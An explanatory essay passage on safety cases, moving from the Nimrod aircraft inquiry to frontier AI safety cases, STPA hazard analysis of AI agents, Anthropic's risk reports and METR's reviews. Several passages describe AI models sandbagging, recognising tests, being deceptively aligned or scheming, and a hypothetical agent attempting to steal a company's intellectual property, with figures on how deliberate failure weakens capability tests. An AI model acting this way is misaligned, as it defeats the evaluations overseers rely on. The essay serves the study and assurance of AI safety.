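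The researchers applied this approach to safety-critical software for a British military aircraft. The project used a published set of software safety principles to represent practice as desired. Under the first principle, engineers must define requirements to deal with every way the software could contribute to a hazard. The researchers turned this principle into seven criteria they could check, such as a clear description of the software and a list of the relevant hazards. They then compared these criteria with the aviation guideline ARP 4754A and its companion documents, which represented practice as required.

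The guideline fully met only one of the seven criteria, which was to describe where and how the system would operate. It did not call for a hazard log and gave no clear way to trace a hazard to a safety requirement. Some steps needed documents that no other step produced. For example, engineers were supposed to use "software design details" to verify the system, but the guideline didn't specify who should write them, when, or what they should contain.

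A company could therefore follow the guideline and still leave important work undone. Osborne and colleagues point out that companies may fill these gaps with their own procedures, so a gap in the guideline doesn't prove that any aircraft is unsafe. Their published results compare only desired and required practice. Osborne's 2024 thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, extends the work to a model of observed practice.

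In many of the other Nimrod failures, people did not do what the rules already required. QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant standards, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The 2024 study cannot show how often this happens elsewhere. Osborne and colleagues know of no long-term observation of safety engineers at work. Such a study would take a lot of time and money and need impartial observers. Interviews are cheaper, but they reveal only what people are willing to disclose.

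Haddon-Cave's criticisms are similar to Cullen's, which is the best evidence that Nimrod was not unique. Both are judgements by experienced investigators, not counts from a random sample. They suggest that long, unread, outsourced safety cases were common, but that it was probably much rarer for one organisation to leave a known catastrophic hazard unresolved and for two others to accept the result.

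### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the problem lies partly in the idea of a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she opposed basing American regulation on safety cases. When she summarized her arguments in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes*, she listed confirmation bias first. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who follow their argument tend to adopt the same view. She also doubts that regulators have the expertise to assess a different argument for every system, and prefers rules based on past experience.

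The Nimrod fits this description well. Its analysts believed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and 30 years of flying seemed to confirm it. Even the fuel leaks could reassure them, because none had yet destroyed an aircraft. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson cites the accident as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments instead of making the system safe.

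Leveson (2014) argued in a later message that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because engineers do not choose what to tell the regulator. If a rule had required fire suppression in any compartment containing both fuel pipes and a very hot duct, an inspector could have applied it to the Nimrod without deciding how likely a fire was. But somebody still has to inspect properly, and the Nimrod project team had a safety plan that it did not follow.

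Another participant, Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft for the American regulator did not suffer from the same bias "in spades". His question challenges Leveson's argument but cannot refute it without data on how often either group makes such errors. She could reply that detailed rules protect the civil aircraft engineers from the bias.

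Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and say that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says research has shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Defeaters are one response to the bias, and Haddon-Cave's proposed change of name had a similar purpose.

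Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, Wilkinson singles this out as a "bold statement". Comparing industries would prove little, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulations, and governments may require safety cases because accidents are already a concern. A fairer test would compare similar installations with and without a safety case requirement.

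One participant's summary in *NYTimes* reports broad agreement between the two sides that a safety case cannot replace competent review and makes a strong, adversarial reviewer more necessary. Their main scientific disagreement was whether writing the argument down makes good review harder. The Nimrod accident cannot settle that question, because QinetiQ signed off the case without reading BAE's reports.

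Leveson's preference for rules is most convincing where engineers know from long experience what goes wrong, as they do with fuel and hot pipes. It is harder to apply to new technologies, including frontier AI, because regulators have few past accidents to base rules on.

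## Safety cases and hazard analysis for frontier AI

A safety case doesn't require a record of past accidents, because the developer can argue from whatever evidence it has. This made safety cases attractive for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how the idea spread. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, also discussed them.

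Companies were already relying on unwritten safety arguments. They tested models for dangerous abilities before release and treated low scores as a reason to go ahead. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) tried to make that reasoning explicit so that people could see exactly where they disagreed with it.

### From a claim about risk to a test score

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. This is an inability argument. (Other arguments rely on safeguards that would stop the model, or on evidence that it will behave well.) Goemans and colleagues worked one out for cyberattacks and left the test results blank for a developer to fill in. With some steps left out, it runs as follows:

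| Claim | How the developer supports it |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Divide attacks into known kinds and new kinds, and deal with each |
| The model does not make known kinds of attack unacceptably likely | List scenarios and examine at least the easiest |
| In one scenario, the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Choose test tasks that stand in for the real ones |
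| With the model, a non-expert scores below an apprentice on those tasks | Run the tests, with people using the model and with the model working alone |
| The scores reflect the best the model can do | Record how testers tried to improve them, and have outsiders review the records |

The test tasks are puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. To decide what counts as a dangerous score, evaluators give the same puzzles to people of known skill. Suppose there are 40 puzzles. Using only internet search, non-experts solve four on average and apprentices solve 16. If non-experts who also have the model solve ten, the model has helped them, but not enough to match an apprentice, so the claim holds.

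However, it holds only for skill. A model that let one non-expert attempt a hundred times as many attacks could pass the same test. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a better framework would also have to cover the number of attacks.

The template by Goemans and colleagues names eight defeaters, compared with 105 in the collider case. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues leave several unanswered, for a full safety case to address.

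### Where the argument weakens for a general-purpose model

A level crossing has one function and the collider case dealt with one kind of damage, but users can ask a general-purpose model for anything they think of. In the template, a scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target, so five kinds of attacker, eight methods and four kinds of target would give 160 scenarios for cyberattacks alone.

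Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest tasks, since a model that fails at those will probably fail at the rest. That assumption is reasonable for human attackers, whose skills tend to develop in a familiar order, but riskier for a language model, which can search far more code than any novice and still get stuck on a puzzle that a novice finds easy.

New kinds of attack cannot go on the list, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. That last step is impossible if the developer has published the model's weights, because other people will have copies. Even a company that runs the model on its own computers would lose money by switching it off, which is another of the template's defeaters.

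It is also hard to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Suppose a second team gives the model in the toy example better instructions and some software tools, and non-experts using it now solve 17 puzzles. The original claim was false, although the first team reported its results honestly. Network verification cannot establish this limit, because it does not yet work for whole language models of this size. Testers therefore have to try every technique they know until the scores stop rising, and set the danger level low enough to leave a margin. Nobody knows how big that margin should be, because a hostile government, for example, might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen.

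Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. Claude has found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed in open-source libraries, so Anthropic could hardly argue that its best models can't help find vulnerabilities.

Test scores may be misleading if a model can tell it is being tested. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as hypothetical. By contrast, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

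The measure of evidence from Assurance 2.0 shows how much deliberate failure weakens a capability test. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 99% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 11% of the time when it tries to pass. A failed test then has a weight of 0.8 as evidence that the model lacks the ability. If capable models recognise half of all tests and fail those on purpose, they fail about 56% of the time overall, and the weight drops to 0.28. If they recognise 90% of tests, it drops to 0.04, so a failed test provides almost no evidence that the ability is absent.

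One safeguard against a model hiding an ability is to train it on examples of successful solutions, which should raise its score. But this training can fail, for instance because the examples are poor, so a score that stays low does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York approve of bringing safety cases to AI but think most of the published work starts too late. Aircraft engineers make an engine safe through design decisions, then run tests to confirm that they worked. The AI arguments mostly start with a finished model and rest on testers having found nothing wrong with it. A fuller case would also cover earlier choices, such as what to remove from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

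The comparison with aircraft is slightly unfair, because an engineer can calculate how strong a fan blade needs to be, while nobody can predict exactly which abilities a training run will produce. A safety case for an AI model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model. But a developer that leaves its training decisions out of the safety case is still discarding some of its evidence.

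A second complaint, about notation, is that the cyber template rests its claim about new kinds of attack directly on three pieces of evidence (a monitoring programme, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan) without an argument for why these are enough. The missing argument matters in practice because it would have to compare how fast an attack could do damage with how fast the developer would notice and respond. Goemans and colleagues record this doubt as a defeater but do not resolve it.

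Feakins and colleagues also find that work on AI safety cases skips much of the risk assessment that should come first. Safety engineers normally identify hazards, eliminate the ones they can, reduce the others, and record what remains and who accepted it. The AI work tends to start from a few catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues defined in an influential 2024 paper as harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, would become a hazard under that definition, and who would decide.

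### An example that starts with training

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this goal, they consider two dangers. The model could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, or it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and cite published research as evidence.

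They also work through how a developer might reduce the CBRN risk:

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Identify the source: the model learns about dangerous subjects from its training data | Developers cannot remove all such material from so much data |
| Use human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests | Some requests still get through |
| Train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers | A smaller risk, which the person responsible must accept or reduce further |

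The person responsible may also have to accept side effects. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

This record would make it much easier to find out who accepted which risk, which took the Nimrod inquiry a great deal of work. But the example does not estimate how much risk each step removes, and some of the evidence about deception still comes from tests. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing hidden goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The measured rate would also fall if the training had made the model better at recognising the tests. Like the work it criticises, the example has not been filled in for a real model.

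Goemans and colleagues addressed some of this criticism before it was made. They focused one template on deployment and expected later safety cases to inform decisions about whether to start or continue training. They thought a safety case covering every risk over a system's whole life was not yet feasible. They also suggested using STPA or FMEA to support the claim that a developer had found all the major risks. Similarly, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, did not claim that an earlier inability sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

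Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect safety case makes developers reason more carefully and helps critics see which step to attack. This is a fair defence of a template, but it would not justify a company treating a filled-in template as a complete safety case.

### Trying STPA on AI systems

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. To show what a systematic method might add, Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent can read and write the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

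The model of the company has 14 parts, including developers, security staff, AI models and the software that connects them. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on the loss of intellectual property. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because the company is rushing to finish a project. In another, the software's command to clear the agent's memory fails, and no feedback reveals the failure. Tests of the agent's abilities would miss both problems, because the first comes from the company's priorities and the second from ordinary software.

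Mylius traced only four unsafe control actions to their causes. The control actions are numbered up to at least 24, and each can be unsafe in four ways, so a full analysis would have to consider at least 96 combinations. The results show how the method works, but not how long a full analysis would take or how many serious problems it would find. Mylius compares the findings with an earlier safety case sketch of the same situation, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and says that other systematic methods might have found the same things.

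Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three real machine learning systems: an alarm for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. A common weakness was missing feedback between teams, because model builders often use data that another group collected earlier for its own purposes.

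Both studies took a lot of expert attention, which language models might reduce. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The three studies compare as follows:

| | Mylius | Rismani and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Research agent in an imaginary company | Three machine learning systems | Trail assistant |
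| Output | 18 hazards, with four unsafe control actions traced to causes | 14 losses and nine control diagrams, with no total for scenarios | 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, merged into 50 |
| Effort reported | No hours given | Interviews, meetings and a workshop, but no total hours | A few minutes and under $2 to generate the hazards |
| Changes by a developer | None reported | None reported | None reported |

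The list of 1,159 hazards cost $2, but somebody has to judge them, which would take 97 hours at five minutes each. The merged list of 50 mixes serious hazards, such as sending walkers out in hazardous conditions, with minor ones, such as the lack of a central dashboard, much like the military safety cases that Haddon-Cave criticised. Hong and colleagues kept people in charge of merging the hazards and choosing the remedies, and examined possible remedies for only three of the 50.

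STPA also reveals little about what happens inside a model. Rismani and colleagues found that they could not usefully draw a boundary around the model, because its developers do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what it has learned. The method is more useful for analyzing the people and software around the model.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google as evidence that the effort could be worthwhile. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose discovery at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius recommends that an AI company try something similar on one threat, record the hours it takes, and compare the results with its existing list of risks. This would test the method much better than another analysis of an imaginary company.

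### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a different objection to safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that companies should concentrate on gathering evidence. His concern resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias. Mylius notes that Greenblatt also doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, because they would need very strong security and would have to deal with the risk of scheming.

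Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They think his criticism applies to documents that merely confirm a decision. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to be a proper one.

In a 2025 post, Greenblatt recommended risk reports instead, and Anthropic has since begun to publish them. A risk report covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally, whereas a system card describes a new model's abilities and behaviour at its release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial version, with one internal review and one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under its new safety policy, and the company expected to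 publish another every three to six months.

The February report is a more substantial document than the published sketches:

| | Cyber template (2024) | Anthropic's February report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a dozen pages | A little over 100 pages |
| Scope | One kind of misuse of one model | Four kinds of catastrophic risk from all the company's models |
| Evidence | Suggestions for what a developer could provide | Results from tests, audits, monitoring and experience of using the models |
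| Outside checking | Recommended at several steps | METR reviewed the section on automated research |

The amount of argument varies greatly between risks. Anthropic used 45 pages to argue that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible", but only five to argue that the risk from automated research was "very low". The second risk is that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps a misaligned model cause a catastrophe. Anthropic essentially made an inability argument, claiming that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to automate the necessary work.

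METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Its criticisms match steps in the 2024 template closely:

| Question that the template raises | Problem that METR found |
|---|---|
| Has the developer considered every important route to harm? | The argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it |
| Does the test measure the right ability? | A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and poorly designed questions |
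| Did the developer report the results correctly? | Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" |

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field. Some of that reassurance came only after the model's release, so it could not have informed the release decision. Still, unlike QinetiQ in the Nimrod case, METR examined the evidence, found mistakes and published its disagreement. It also expected Anthropic to revise the report.

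### What the August report added

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, is 186 pages long and looks more like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models act on harmful aims of their own, has eight main claims. Claim 1, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, gets about nine pages of argument. Claim 7, that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, gets about two, although every other claim depends on having identified the right threats. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught errors but could not provide independent assurance about Claude.

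The report also shows why a safety argument needs regular revision. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither rating is a probability. Goemans and colleagues had earlier used a verbal threshold in their template because they thought nobody could yet measure these risks reliably. That choice is honest, but it gives outsiders little to test a rating against.

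The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a less prominent disclosure. The filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report, published during that period, listed real-time filters among the company's protections.

The fault was in the system around the model, so better tests of the model would not have revealed it. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the filter does not run, for every route by which people reach the model. The analyst could have found the fault this way if the diagram had included contractors.

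### How much outsiders can check

METR's access has varied between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it received an unredacted version and other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. METR has also tried a comparison across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents inside their own organisations.

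In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The following month, METR's review of the August report's claims about automated research drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought it plausible the models had already crossed.

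*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such work. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. METR's later access looks like a move towards the second level, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, which would have been useful when the filters turned out to be off. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing.

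Evidence can stay private even when an assessor has deeper access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers advance. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. But an outside expert who doubts those conclusions cannot retrace the reasoning the way CERN's engineers could with the collider case.
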